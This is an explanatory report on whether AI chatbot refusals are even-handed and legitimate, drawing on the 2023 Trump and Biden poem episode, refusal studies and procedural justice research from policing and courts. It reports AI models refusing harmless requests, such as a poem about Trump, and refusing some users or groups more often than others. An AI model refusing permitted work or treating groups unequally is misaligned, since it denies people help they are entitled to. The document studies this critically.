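# Perceived Even-Handedness and the Legitimacy of AI Refusals and Moderation

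## What even-handedness and legitimacy mean for an AI refusal

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini refuse some requests. A refusal means declining all or part of a request for reasons of policy, safety or lack of knowledge. A system is even-handed if it applies the same rule in the same way regardless of who makes a request or which group it is about. Many users suspect that chatbots are not even-handed, a suspicion that dates from soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

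### The Trump and Biden poems

In early 2023 Twitter users shared pairs of screenshots showing ChatGPT's responses to requests for poems about Donald Trump and Joe Biden, then president. Asked for a poem about Trump's "positive attributes", ChatGPT declined on the ground that its programming ruled out content that is "partisan, biased or political in nature". Asked about Biden, it produced verses on "a leader with a heart so true". *Is ChatGPT 'woke'?* (2023), a news report on the row, quotes both responses. The fact-checking site Snopes reported the same result in a headline on 31 January. One tweet containing such a pair drew 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who had since cut ties with the company, called it "a serious concern".

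Some conservative critics charged that OpenAI employees had deliberately installed guardrails, meaning restrictions that make a chatbot decline requests. People at the company told Semafor that OpenAI had never made a rule or a training step to avoid Trump, and that its researchers could not say for certain why the refusal happened. The researchers already knew of a category of requests that the model refused but should have answered. Semafor tentatively suggested that human raters had marked down incendiary text and that, because much of the online text about Trump is incendiary, the model had learned to avoid his name as well. If that is right, the system was uneven without anybody intending it. Users could not tell from the refusal whether it was accidental or a matter of policy.

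The result was also less consistent than the screenshots suggested. When the Fox host Laura Ingraham showed a similar pair on air, the refusal had different wording, and The Daily Beast noted that some commentators had no trouble getting the poem. *The politics of AI*, a commentary from the US think tank Brookings, reproduced the lopsided result in mid-April 2023, but on a second try in early May, ChatGPT wrote the Trump poem.

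The complaint continued after the case ended. *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds, published a study in which leading models were twice as likely to refuse to criticise repressive governments.

### How a refusal comes about

OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?*, published on 16 February 2023 in response to critics, describes two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a sentence from a large amount of internet text. In fine-tuning, human reviewers rate sample outputs using written guidelines, and the model generalises from those ratings to requests the reviewers never saw. Some guidelines are concrete ("do not complete requests for illegal content") and some are broad ("avoid taking a position on controversial topics").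 They don't cover every possible request, so whether the model treats a poem praising a president as taking a position depends on whatever pattern it learned from the ratings. OpenAI told reviewers in the guidelines not to favour any political group, and called the biases that emerge anyway "bugs, not features". It also admitted that ChatGPT refused some requests it should have answered and answered some it should have refused.

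A refusal can come from guardrails that developers train into the model or from separate components they build to detect and block harmful content (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*). Companies keep most details of these guardrails private, so outsiders can only vary the input and observe the response.

Chance can also affect whether a model refuses. A language model draws each next piece of text from a set of candidates with different probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. To measure the effect on refusals, Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each (five random seeds at each of four temperatures), and had another model label every response as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the requests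 did not get the same label all twenty times. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three full ones. Inconsistent responses were concentrated where it is unclear what a model should refuse. Larsen counted a request as stable if at least 16 of its 20 responses were alike, and 89% of copyright requests fell below that threshold, while none of the self-harm requests did. The same mechanism applies to a large commercial chatbot asked for a harmless poem, although these percentages don't.

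Screenshots can make an even-handed chatbot look biased. Suppose a chatbot refuses to write a poem about a president half the time, whoever the president is. A user who asks once about Trump and once about Biden has a one in four chance of getting a refusal for Trump and a poem for Biden, and the same chance of the reverse. If thousands of people try this, both results will almost certainly occur, and people tend to share the one that confirms what they already suspected. Ten refusals in ten tries for Trump and ten poems in ten tries for Biden would be much stronger evidence of bias, because that would happen by chance only about once in a million.

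The 2023 result was probably more than luck, since different people got it with different wordings from January to April. But screenshots don't show how many times people tried each prompt, so nobody can tell from them how large the gap was. Brookings also points out that seemingly small changes to a prompt can produce very different responses. A fair comparison, called a paired-prompt test, therefore changes only the name and repeats both versions many times.

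### What counts as uneven

The poem case concerns the person or group a request is *about*. It is an example of selective refusal, in which a system declines a request about one group but answers the matching request about another. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models declined to write toxic text about some demographic groups but wrote it about others, including more dominant ones.

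Treatment can also depend on who is asking. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B the same tasks with one word changed in the user's self-introduction. The model was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who gave his race as Black than one who gave it as White. This kind of unevenness is harder for users to spot than the poem kind, which anyone can check by typing in two names, because few people think of asking the same question as somebody else.

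Unequal *rates* of refusal can arise without any difference in treatment. The clearest example is Community Notes, a programme that lets users of X (formerly Twitter) flag posts as misleading. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) found that the programme flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, though Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X's users. These totals alone can't show that the system is biased, since the two groups may have posted different things, but a Republican who sees only the totals may well conclude that it is.

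Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, describe the same problem for chatbots and a way to correct for it. Take an invented case. A chatbot refuses 90% of toxic requests and 5% of harmless ones, and does so identically for every group. Of the requests about group A, 60% are toxic. Of those about group B, 20% are. The chatbot then refuses

- for group A: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 5% = 56%
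- for group B: 0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 5% = 22%

The correction is to measure each group's refusal rates on toxic and harmless requests separately, then take a weighted average using the same share of toxic requests for every group. If that share is 40%, both groups have an average refusal rate of 39% and the gap disappears. A gap that remains after the correction is a sign of different treatment.

The example also shows that equal treatment and equal outcomes can conflict. To bring 56% and 22% together, the chatbot would have to let through more toxic requests about group A or refuse more harmless ones about group B, and either change would mean treating like requests differently. Even-handedness, as defined above, means equal treatment. A critic can fairly object that an evenly applied rule may itself be slanted, since somebody had to decide what "toxic" covers. Renault and colleagues partly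 meet that objection, because a post on X counts as misleading only when a diverse range of users agree that it is, with no fact-checkers involved. The objection is stronger against chatbot companies, which write their own guidelines. Brookings goes further and calls an unbiased chatbot an impossible goal, because people disagree about what is neutral. Brookings may be right, but a test can still show whether a model treats two names alike.

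### Two meanings of legitimacy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates a descriptive meaning of the word from a normative one. In the descriptive sense, which goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, a regime is legitimate when the people under it hold a certain belief about it that makes them willing to obey. Social scientists now usually call this perceived legitimacy. In *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, the psychologist Tyler similarly treats an authority as legitimate when people regard it as entitled to have its decisions and rules accepted and followed. Normative legitimacy depends on whether the authority actually has that right, or whether good reasons justify its power, regardless of what people believe. An authority can therefore have one kind of legitimacy without the other, since a regime with no right to rule can win people's faith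 through propaganda, and people can reject a decision-maker who has done everything properly.

The normative question may not even arise for a chatbot. The philosopher John Rawls treats legitimacy as primarily about justifying coercive power, and a company that declines to write a poem coerces no one. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) argues that legitimacy still matters because AI companies, like social media companies before them, set rules that shape what very large numbers of people can say and find out. The public sees this as a public function, yet no political community authorised the companies to perform it. Abiri is writing about perceived legitimacy, and argues that good performance does not secure it. People also ask what right a company has to set the rules, so even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis.

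Perceived legitimacy is also different from agreeing with a decision. Someone who loathes Trump may be pleased that the AI refused to write the poem and still think a software company has no right to decide which politicians get poems. The two are hard to separate in surveys because people who like an outcome tend to speak well of whoever produced it.

### What it means to accept a refusal

Tyler distinguishes people who obey because they fear punishment from people who defer voluntarily. Fear works only while the threat is present, so people who obey out of fear often go back to what they were doing once the police have gone or they have left the courtroom, and they evade decisions when they can.

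Users can nearly always get around a chatbot's refusal. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes the usage policies of free chatbots as few and hard to enforce, and notes that users can regenerate a reply they dislike. They can also reword the request, pretend to be someone else or switch to a rival product. A provider can close an account, but that is a much milder penalty than a fine or prison. A refusal also withholds help rather than ordering the user to do something, so there is less to disobey.

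Accepting a refusal means only that the user lets it stand rather than retrying, evading it or leaving. Rule-following means that the user later obeys the provider's rules, for instance by no longer asking for things they forbid. Perceived legitimacy could matter more here than in court, because a chatbot has few other means of securing compliance, or it could matter less, because a refusal inconveniences users so little that few ask whether the company was entitled to refuse.

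Users' behaviour is an unreliable measure of whether they see a refusal as even-handed or legitimate. Trying again is often sensible rather than defiant, because the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. A user who doesn't try again may have accepted the refusal, lost interest, or left furious.

### Four links from unevenness to behaviour

The worry that uneven refusals undermine a chatbot's rules is really a chain of four claims:

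1. The system is uneven.
2. Users notice the unevenness, or believe in it.
3. That belief lowers the system's perceived legitimacy.
4. Lower perceived legitimacy changes what users do.

Losses along such a chain multiply, so the overall effect can be small even when no single step looks especially weak. In an invented example, if one in three users who meet an uneven refusal notices it, one in three of those thinks less of the company's right to refuse, and one in three of those behaves differently as a result, the refusal changes the behavior of only one user in 27.

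Each link can also fail independently. People can believe a chatbot is uneven when it isn't. The coin-flipping chatbot described above treats every president alike, but its critics would still have screenshots that seem to show bias. People can also form this belief without first-hand experience. Most of the people behind those 29 million views had presumably not run the prompts themselves.

Users can miss real unevenness. A chatbot replies to one person at a time, as Semafor observed, so users have little to compare their own treatment with. Many refusals also don't look like refusals. Of the 1,743 that Haq and Saldías recorded, 1,705 were soft, meaning the model sidestepped the task, for example by asking for the full prompt, instead of citing a policy. A user could easily mistake a soft refusal for a glitch.

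Users might believe that a system is uneven without finding it less legitimate. In *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and varied who had supposedly made them: paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants' agreement with a decision affected perceived legitimacy more than who had made it. The experiment did not vary even-handedness, so it is only suggestive here, but users may be content with a rule they see as lopsided if they like the side it favours. Theories of procedural justice predict more discontent, because they hold that people care about neutral rules and a chance to be heard apart from the outcome they get.

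Finally, a loss of legitimacy may not change everyday use. Abiri notes that social media spread speech faster and further even as the public questioned the platforms' right to set the rules. Someone can think a chatbot's refusals are illegitimate and still pay for it because it writes good code. The consequences may then be political pressure for regulation, which wouldn't appear in records of users' retries and departures.

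## Why fair procedures might make people accept a refusal

The idea that people will put up with an unwelcome decision if they think it was reached fairly comes from 1970s research on legal disputes. Psychologists study it as procedural justice, which means how fair people think a decision-maker was in reaching a decision and in treating them, whatever the decision was. It is the main theoretical reason to expect that users will be less willing to accept refusals from a chatbot that seems uneven. Psychologists disagree about why people care about procedure, and how far the idea applies to chatbots depends on the answer.

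### Control over the process

The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker set out the first theory in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They distinguished process control, meaning how far people in a dispute can present their own evidence and arguments, from decision control, meaning whether they have any say in the result. *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, MacCoun's 2005 review of the field, describes how much of each kind of control people have in common procedures. In bargaining, they keep both. In mediation, they give a third party some control over the process but still make the decision themselves. In an adversarial trial, they keep process control, but a judge decides. In an inquisitorial procedure, they have neither, because an inquisitor both investigates and decides.

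Thibaut and Walker described such procedures to American students without using words like "judge" or "lawyer", and a strong majority picked the adversarial one as the fairest. Later studies found the same preference in European countries whose own courts are inquisitorial. Thibaut and Walker attributed the preference to self-interest, since people who have to let someone else decide will want to argue their case to improve their chances.

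A chatbot's users don't decide whether it refuses a request, but they can usually argue for as long as they like, and the model replies each time. A separate filter that blocks the message gives them no chance to argue.

In 1980 the psychologist Gerald Leventhal widened the list of what makes a procedure fair. Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions*, give the six rules:

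- **consistency**: the decision-maker applies the procedure in the same way each time
- **bias suppression**: self-interest and prejudice play no part
- accuracy: the decision rests on correct information
- correctability: people can get a wrong decision changed
- representation: the procedure takes account of everyone it affects
- ethicality: it meets ordinary moral standards

The two in bold are the even-handedness rules, and a system can satisfy one without the other. A chatbot that refused every request for a poem about Trump, no matter who asked or how often, would be consistent but still biased. The coin-flipping chatbot described earlier has no bias, but it treats identical requests differently.

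### Standing in a group

Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a different explanation in 1988, which they called the group-value model. In this model, people want to know whether their groups value them, and they judge this by how those in charge treat them. They look for neutrality, a trustworthy decision-maker, and signs of their own standing, such as politeness and respect.

The two explanations differ about what a user loses from an uneven refusal. If self-interest is all that matters, the user loses only the poem they asked for. But a Trump supporter who never wanted a poem may still take offence if standing matters, because the refusal seems to put people like them below the other side.

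An experiment that Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990 tried to separate the effect of being heard from the effect of influencing the decision. Students doing a simulated job learned that they faced a demanding workload. Some had no chance to comment. Some commented on a tentative decision, and the experimenter then adopted a schedule closer to what they had asked for. The rest were told that the decision was final but that they could comment anyway, and then heard the same decision again. Commenting before the decision was final produced the highest fairness ratings, but commenting when it could not change the decision still produced higher ratings than having no chance to comment.

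That result is weaker evidence against pure self-interest than it first seems. The students who spoke before the decision also got a better schedule, so part of their satisfaction may have come from the outcome. Those who spoke only after the decision still felt more in control than those who had said nothing, so they may have partly believed that speaking had helped. Hildreth, Moore and Blader (2014) take up that possibility in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* and argue that having a voice makes people think they will get what they want.

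If people value an appeal because it corrects errors, they should value it more when errors are common. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, had 1,919 American job seekers choose between pairs of imaginary AI hiring systems with randomly varied features. Offering an appeal made them about 16 percentage points more likely to choose a system, and this figure changed by less than 3 points either way between systems that wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and systems that wrongly rejected 30%. That suggests people value an appeal partly for its own sake. However, the descriptions didn't say how well the appeal worked, and respondents may not have calculated how much more useful it would be when errors were common. An independent bias audit, the feature closest to even-handedness, added only about 7 points. People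 seem to care more about a remedy they can use themselves than about a check on how the system treats groups.

### From fairness to deference

Tyler's later work turns the theory into four elements. Tracey Meares, a law professor who works with Tyler, lists them in Reimagining the Internet's *Justice That We Can Trust with Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler*, a podcast interview:

1. voice, the chance to give one's side
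2. respect, including concern for one's rights
3. neutrality, meaning decisions based on facts, free from bias and open to view
4. trustworthy motives, which lead people to expect good treatment in future

When people see these elements in an authority's conduct, they come to regard the authority as legitimate, so they defer to its decisions and follow its rules without needing to be threatened.

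SMGI's *The Procedural Justice Framework for Tech Professionals*, a guide from a Yale Law School research group, applies the elements of procedural justice to social media. In its example of failed neutrality, a platform removes a user's post but leaves up equivalent posts from accounts with different politics.

In 1989, the political scientist James Gibson disputed the order of this path, suggesting that people who already regard an institution as legitimate may assume that its procedures are fair. In American survey data, he found a correlation of 0.42 between perceived fairness and legitimacy and one of 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance. The correlation between fairness and acceptance was only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Tyler and a colleague replied that a correlation of about this size is expected if fairness affects acceptance only through legitimacy, because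 0.42 × 0.15 is about 0.06.

The reply shows that the data fit Tyler's path, but they also fit Gibson's. If legitimacy came first and produced both the belief in fairness and the acceptance, the multiplication would still give 0.06. MacCoun thinks that Tyler has since gathered enough evidence to support the path from fairness to legitimacy, but that causation almost surely runs in both directions. For a chatbot, the reverse direction would mean that people find its refusals unfair because they already distrust the company.

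### Why fairness should matter most to people who lose

Brockner and Wiesenfeld reviewed results from 45 samples and found that the fairness of a procedure matters most when the outcome is bad. One study followed employees through a year-long pay freeze. Half attended workshops that explained the decision and showed that managers had considered employees' concerns. The hardship caused by the freeze strongly affected how much employees trusted the company, but only among those who had not attended.

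A short equation captures the pattern:

acceptance = a + b(outcome) + c(fairness) + d(outcome × fairness)

Outcome is 0 if a refusal blocks something the user wanted and 1 if the user agrees with it or hardly minds. Fairness is 1 if the user thinks the procedure was fair and 0 otherwise. With invented values of a = 2, b = 4, c = 3 and d = −2.5, acceptance on a ten-point scale is as follows.

| | Seems unfair | Seems fair | Gain from fairness |
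|---|---|---|---|
| User minds the refusal | 2 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 3 |
| User hardly minds | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 4 + 3 − 2.5 = 6.5 | 0.5 |

The negative d makes the gain smaller in the bottom row. Suppose nine in ten participants in an experiment hardly mind being refused and gain 0.5 from fairness, while the rest gain 3. The average gain is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75, and the experimenter may conclude that fairness barely matters, even though it matters a good deal to one participant in ten.

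One explanation for a negative d is self-interest: people expect a fair procedure to give them better results next time, so today's loss hurts less. Another is the group-value model, in which people who feel respected depend less on the material result. According to Brockner and Wiesenfeld, both explanations share the idea that a bad or unexpected result makes people look for a reason, and the procedure is an obvious place to look. A hint of bias may not trouble people who win. In a mock trial that Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, some students learned that the judge was friendly with the opposing lawyer. The losers among them were highly dissatisfied with the procedure, but the winners were especially satisfied with it, apparently because they had won in spite of the judge.

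The pattern is less uniform than one might assume from the number 45. The review's summary table lists studies that found a significant interaction on at least one main measure, while a footnote covers several that found none or the opposite. One study in the table found it in only 5 of 18 possible places. The review also doesn't pool the results, so it gives no average size for d.

A simpler explanation is that fairness raises winners' ratings less than losers' because people who win under an unfair procedure already give ratings near the top of the scale. In one mock-trial study, the mean in that condition was 8.83 out of 9. But the same pattern appeared on another measure in that study, where the mean was 5.25. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found few ratings near the top elsewhere, so this probably isn't the full explanation.

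A fair procedure could also make a bad outcome harder to accept. *The Importance of Perceived Procedural Justice Among Defendants With a Non-Western Background*, a study of Dutch criminal cases, notes that an unfair procedure gives people who lose something other than themselves to blame. A refusal that seems fair implies that something was wrong with the request, so some users might find it easier to accept a refusal from a chatbot they consider biased. The exceptions in the 1996 review also tended to involve how people evaluated themselves.

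### Judging a refusal without seeing anyone else's

People often judge whether their result was fair by comparing it with what others got. Van den Bos, Lind and colleagues (1997), in *How do I judge my outcome when I do not know the outcome of others?*, proposed that people who can't make this comparison judge by the procedure instead, reasoning that if the decision-maker behaved fairly, the result was probably fair too. According to MacCoun's summary of the finding, having a voice made less difference to people who knew how others had fared.

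Chatbot users seldom see anyone else's refusals, so they probably rely heavily on procedure to judge whether their own was fair. But they see only their own conversation. They can tell whether a refusal is polite, whether it gives a reason, and whether explaining themselves makes any difference. They can't tell whether the rule is even-handed, because that depends on how the chatbot answers other requests, so they have to guess from the tone and the stated reason. As a result, they may see a polite refusal from a biased system as fair and a curt one from an even-handed system as unfair.

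Someone who sees shared screenshots of an AI writing a poem about Biden but refusing to write one about Trump knows what the other side got and no longer needs a substitute for that information. Explanations and good manners should then count for less. *Children Consider Procedures, Outcomes, and Emotions When Judging the Fairness of Inequality* cites several studies suggesting that procedures have little effect on adults' fairness judgements when attention is drawn to unequal outcomes.

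### Rival explanations

The simplest rival explanation is that people call fair whatever favours them. Fairness and acceptance would then rise together in surveys even if fairness had no effect on acceptance. There is good evidence that outcomes can outweigh procedure. In Linda Skitka's research on "moral mandates", which MacCoun reviews, people who had independent evidence of a defendant's innocence thought a conviction unfair however proper the trial. A user who is certain that a request was right may be just as unmoved by an even-handed refusal.

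Still, people don't judge fairness only by self-interest. *An illusion of unfairness in random coin flips* reports 11 studies in which 5,925 participants won or lost on a coin toss. Losers thought the process less fair if their opponent had tossed the coin, although this couldn't affect the odds. But winners also thought it less fair if they had tossed the coin themselves, which self-interest doesn't explain. Chance also partly decides which users a chatbot refuses, and the company always runs that process.

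Partisans may also see bias against them in a source that has none. The psychologists Robert Vallone, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper called this the hostile media phenomenon in 1985, after showing pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students the same television coverage of a massacre in Beirut. Each side thought the coverage favoured the other. One explanation is that committed people take their own view as the neutral point, so a report halfway between the two sides looks slanted to both. Similarly, *Procedural Justice and Policing* (2016) quotes work by Roseanna Sommers in which viewers' identification with the police influenced whether they thought an officer in a video had made decisions fairly. If people react to chatbots in the same way, which experiments discussed later examine, making refusals more even-handed would do little to make them look even-handed.

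According to reactance theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1966, people who believe they are free to do something want it more when somebody stops them, and they try to get the freedom back. They may do the forbidden thing anyway or turn against whoever forbade it. A chatbot user who rewords a refused request five times may be trying to regain that freedom. Fairness plays no part in the theory, so refusing everyone equally wouldn't remove the provocation and could provoke more people.

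Some users may accept that a refusal is even-handed and polite and still think the subject is none of the company's business. Rick Trinkner, Jonathan Jackson and Tyler developed this point about the police in 2018, calling it bounded authority. People expect officers to stay within certain limits, and courtesy doesn't excuse an officer who interferes in matters outside them. Refusing to help build a bomb probably falls within the limits most people would set for a chatbot. Refusing to write a poem about one president may fall outside them, and refusing poems about all presidents would be even-handed but open to the same objection. Abiri makes the same complaint about companies' right to set the rules, and here it comes from within the procedural justice tradition.

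### Whether the theory carries over to chatbots

According to the group-value model, fair treatment is a sign of your standing only if you and the authority belong to a common group that you care about. Studies in MacCoun's review generally support this. Procedure matters more to people who identify strongly with the shared group, and less to members of minorities who identify strongly with their own group and weakly with the wider society. In conflicts between groups, people care more about getting what they want.

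Presumably few people feel that they and OpenAI belong to the same group. If the model is right, a conservative who regards Silicon Valley as the other side will care much more about the outcome than about whether the procedure was fair. But a refusal could still hurt someone's sense of their standing in society at large. A Black user who discovered that a chatbot refused Black users more often might well feel insulted, even without feeling any tie to the company.

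The theory was also developed around people whose authority is recognised, such as judges, who hold an office. A chatbot is closer to a product, and people usually care whether a product works. Meares argues that the theory is social psychology and so applies to anyone who is human, but in an exchange with a chatbot only the user is human.

Evidence on how people react to automated decisions is mixed. SMGI reports that social media users often feel that a computer has screened their case without regard for them as individuals, and that many find this disrespectful. The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment valued having a human involved about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. Yet *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants in which people who received an unfavourable decision thought it fairer from an AI than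 from a human, because they saw the AI as unemotional.

These findings can all be true if people want a human before they know the result but blame a human more after a bad one, or if they find machines disrespectful but impartial. If the second explanation is right, a reputation for impartiality is the most useful thing a chatbot has when it refuses a request. That reputation is easy to lose. Choi and Chao found that reminding people of AI's potential biases weakened its advantage.

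The self-interest explanation assumes less, only that people expect to come back, and many chatbot users return every day. Even if they feel no bond with anyone, they have a practical reason to want consistent refusals, because they can learn what the system won't do and stop wasting time on it. This part of the theory probably carries over to chatbots most easily, although chance variation of the kind Larsen measured makes it harder for users to learn what will be refused.

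A chance to explain themselves might matter more to chatbot users, who have little at stake and can go elsewhere, than to defendants in court. Van Prooijen, Van den Bos and Wilke (2007), in *Procedural justice in authority relations*, found in two experiments that the chance to speak, or voice, had less influence on people whose outcomes depended strongly on the authority. Their explanation is that such people assume the authority may not consider their views.

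### When fair treatment pacifies people

If having a say makes people feel better about a decision even when it cannot change the decision, an authority can use it to keep them quiet. MacCoun describes a settlement conference in which the lawyers were satisfied with the terms, but the plaintiff insisted on a proper hearing. The judge put on a robe and staged one in an otherwise empty courtroom, listening as she gave her account from the witness chair. She then agreed to the settlement. Critics of procedural justice research call this false consciousness, a Marxist term for people's failure to see how a system works against them. They worry that respect and a hearing are easy to provide and can distract people from plainly unjust results.

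A chatbot company could do the same at almost no cost by having the model apologise, give a reason and invite comments that nobody reads, while the model went on refusing one group more often than another. Users can't see each other's refusals, so this politeness might be enough to prevent complaints.

Tyler replies that the research describes when people defer and takes no position on whether they should. That is a fair defence of the research, but it doesn't help anyone decide how to use the findings. By contrast, *Perceptions of Fairness and Justice* (2012), a law review article, argues that a justice system should put its moral credibility before its perceived legitimacy when it can effectively pursue only one of them.

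MacCoun also sees reasons to doubt that fair procedures generally pacify people. Many of the strongest findings come from disputes between ordinary citizens, where neither result is obviously unjust, and the minority members who feel least attached to the wider society respond less to fair procedure than others do. Learning to live with what one can't change may also be healthy. But MacCoun doesn't dismiss the danger, and proposes testing for it by comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it actually does. This comparison is hard to make for a court, which never hears the same case twice, but researchers can make it for a chatbot with a paired-prompt test.

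## Evidence from police and courts

Police and courts give people unwelcome decisions every day, so most of the real-world evidence on procedural justice comes from them. Surveys mostly support the theory that fair treatment makes people accept decisions and obey rules. Results from field experiments are more mixed, and few studies of either kind separate even-handedness from politeness.

### Surveys of city residents

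The best-known survey is the basis of Tyler's book *Why People Obey the Law* (1990). According to *Understanding Legal Compliance*, Hamilton's (1991) review of the book, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984 and questioned 804 of them again a year later. Whether people obeyed the law depended most on whether they believed that breaking it was wrong and that the authorities were legitimate. Both beliefs mattered more than self-interest, such as fear of punishment. Perceived legitimacy depended heavily on whether people thought the authorities followed fair procedures.

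In *Obeying the Law in America*, an essay on the same findings, Tyler points out that conscience supports some laws much more than others. Most people think murder is wrong, but many Americans see nothing wrong with copying software or ignoring parking rules. Many of the requests that chatbots refuse are closer to copying software than to murder, at least to the person asking. Conscience won't stop someone from asking again for a rude poem about a president, so respect for the company's right to refuse would have to.

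Tyler interviewed people twice, so he could check whether their views changed after they dealt with the police or the courts. But only 291 people in the second round had had an encounter in which they had something at stake. Hamilton considers the repeat interviews the study's great strength and also the part that most needs replication, because several causal models can fit the same data.

Two surveys of New Yorkers, one by post in 2001 and one by telephone in 2002, show how large the links are. Each figure below is the rise in the second item, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in the first, holding the other factors in the analysis constant.

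| Link | 2001 (483 people) | 2002 (1,422 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Fair procedures → legitimacy | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Fair distribution of police services and outcomes → legitimacy | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Legitimacy → obeying the law | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Perceived risk of punishment → obeying the law | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Legitimacy was more strongly associated with obedience than fear of punishment was in both years, as Tyler's theory predicts. Multiplying the link from perceived fairness to legitimacy by the link from legitimacy to obedience gives 0.62 × 0.22 ≈ 0.14 for 2001 and 0.35 × 0.14 ≈ 0.05 for 2002. So even if both links are causal, a person who rates the police one standard deviation fairer would be only about 0.05 to 0.14 standard deviations more law-abiding. All the factors together explained 9% of the variation in obedience in 2001 and 8% in 2002.

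In 2002, Tyler and the psychologist Yuen Huo reported a similar pattern in high-crime parts of Oakland, California. How the police treated people explained more of the differences in residents' opinions of the police than how well officers did their job. They also found that members of different ethnic groups judged their own dealings with police and courts in much the same way.

None of this shows that fair treatment *causes* obedience. *Turning the corner on procedural justice theory* (Trinkner and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways in which causation could run in the other direction. One, from Gibson, is that legitimacy makes procedures seem fair. The other is that people may think better of the police because they themselves obey the law. This is plausible because someone who never speeds, for example, has few unpleasant encounters with traffic officers.

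### Belief in racial profiling

Racial profiling is the closest equivalent in policing to selective refusal. Officers seldom say that they stopped someone because of race, so the person has to infer it, much as a chatbot user has to guess whether someone else would have been refused. *Profiling and Police Legitimacy* (Tyler and Wakslak, 2004) reports four studies of this inference, whether or not it was correct, and draws on telephone interviews. People who thought the police were profiling supported them less.

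They also found that people were less likely to infer profiling when they thought officers used their authority fairly. This helps an honest police force, but it also means that a courteous officer who does stop people by race may escape suspicion, just as the polite but biased chatbot may.

Courtesy may not be enough to make the police seem fair when stops are frequent, though. *Street Stops and Police Legitimacy*, a survey of young men in cities, found that their judgements of whether the police acted fairly and lawfully shaped whether they accepted police decisions and how legitimate they thought the police were. The number of stops and their intrusiveness also affected those judgements. A young man who is stopped every month has some evidence about how the police choose people to stop, even if every officer is polite.

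The political scientist Austin Sarat argued in 1977 that perceived unequal treatment was the most important source of Americans' dissatisfaction with their legal system. The New York surveys allow a rough test, because three of the five questions behind the 2001 measure of fair distribution were about unequal service, such as whether minority residents got worse service than white ones. This measure had no direct link to obeying the law in either year. Its indirect link through legitimacy in 2001 was only about 0.02 (0.11 × 0.22).

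That figure is probably too low, because the analysis held perceived fairness of procedures constant, and people who think the police are biased will rate their procedures as less fair too. The link with support for police discretion was clearer. People who thought the police distributed their services fairly were more willing to give them wide discretion (0.21 in 2001 and 0.09 in 2002). So belief in unequal treatment may make people want limits on whoever enforces the rules more than it makes them break the rules. For a chatbot company, that would mean demands for regulation, with little change in how people use the product.

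Hamilton points to a related difficulty in Tyler's own book, which is that revolutionary leaders tend to talk about who gets what and say little about procedures. Hamilton suggests that fair procedures can sustain an authority for a while, but not once people are short of food.

### Two roadside experiments

Researchers in Queensland, Australia, tested whether fair treatment changes people's views by varying how officers treated drivers at 60 roadside breath-test operations between December 2009 and June 2010. At 30 operations, chosen at random, officers gave the usual test, which took about 20 seconds. At the other 30, they followed a longer script that covered all four of Tyler's elements.

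The US Department of Justice's CrimeSolutions database describes the script in its entry *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*. To convey neutrality, officers told drivers that they were stopping cars at random. They explained their concern about drink-driving, asked drivers for suggestions, and thanked them at the end. *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*, by Mazerolle, Antrobus, Tyler and colleagues, reports that officers also talked about the number of traffic deaths.

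*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police* (Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues, 2012) is based on 2,762 questionnaires returned out of 21,000 handed out, a response rate of 13.2%. Drivers who heard the script thought the police were fairer. They were also more satisfied with the police, by 0.18 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and reported more obedience to the officer's instructions, by 0.07. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally considered small. An effect of 0.07 means that a randomly chosen driver who heard the script would report more obedience than a randomly chosen driver who didn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the script had no effect.

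More drivers in the script group also said the stop had changed their view of the police (17.4% against 12.5%). But drivers weren't asked whether their view had improved or worsened, so this is weaker evidence than it looks.

The police were equally neutral in both groups. They set up the roadblocks so that drivers couldn't avoid them, and race or manner had no more to do with the stop in one group than in the other. The script told drivers about this neutrality but didn't make the stops more neutral. Telling them may have helped, but the script also included thanks, an explanation and a chance to talk, so it is unclear how much of the small improvement came from the statement about neutrality.

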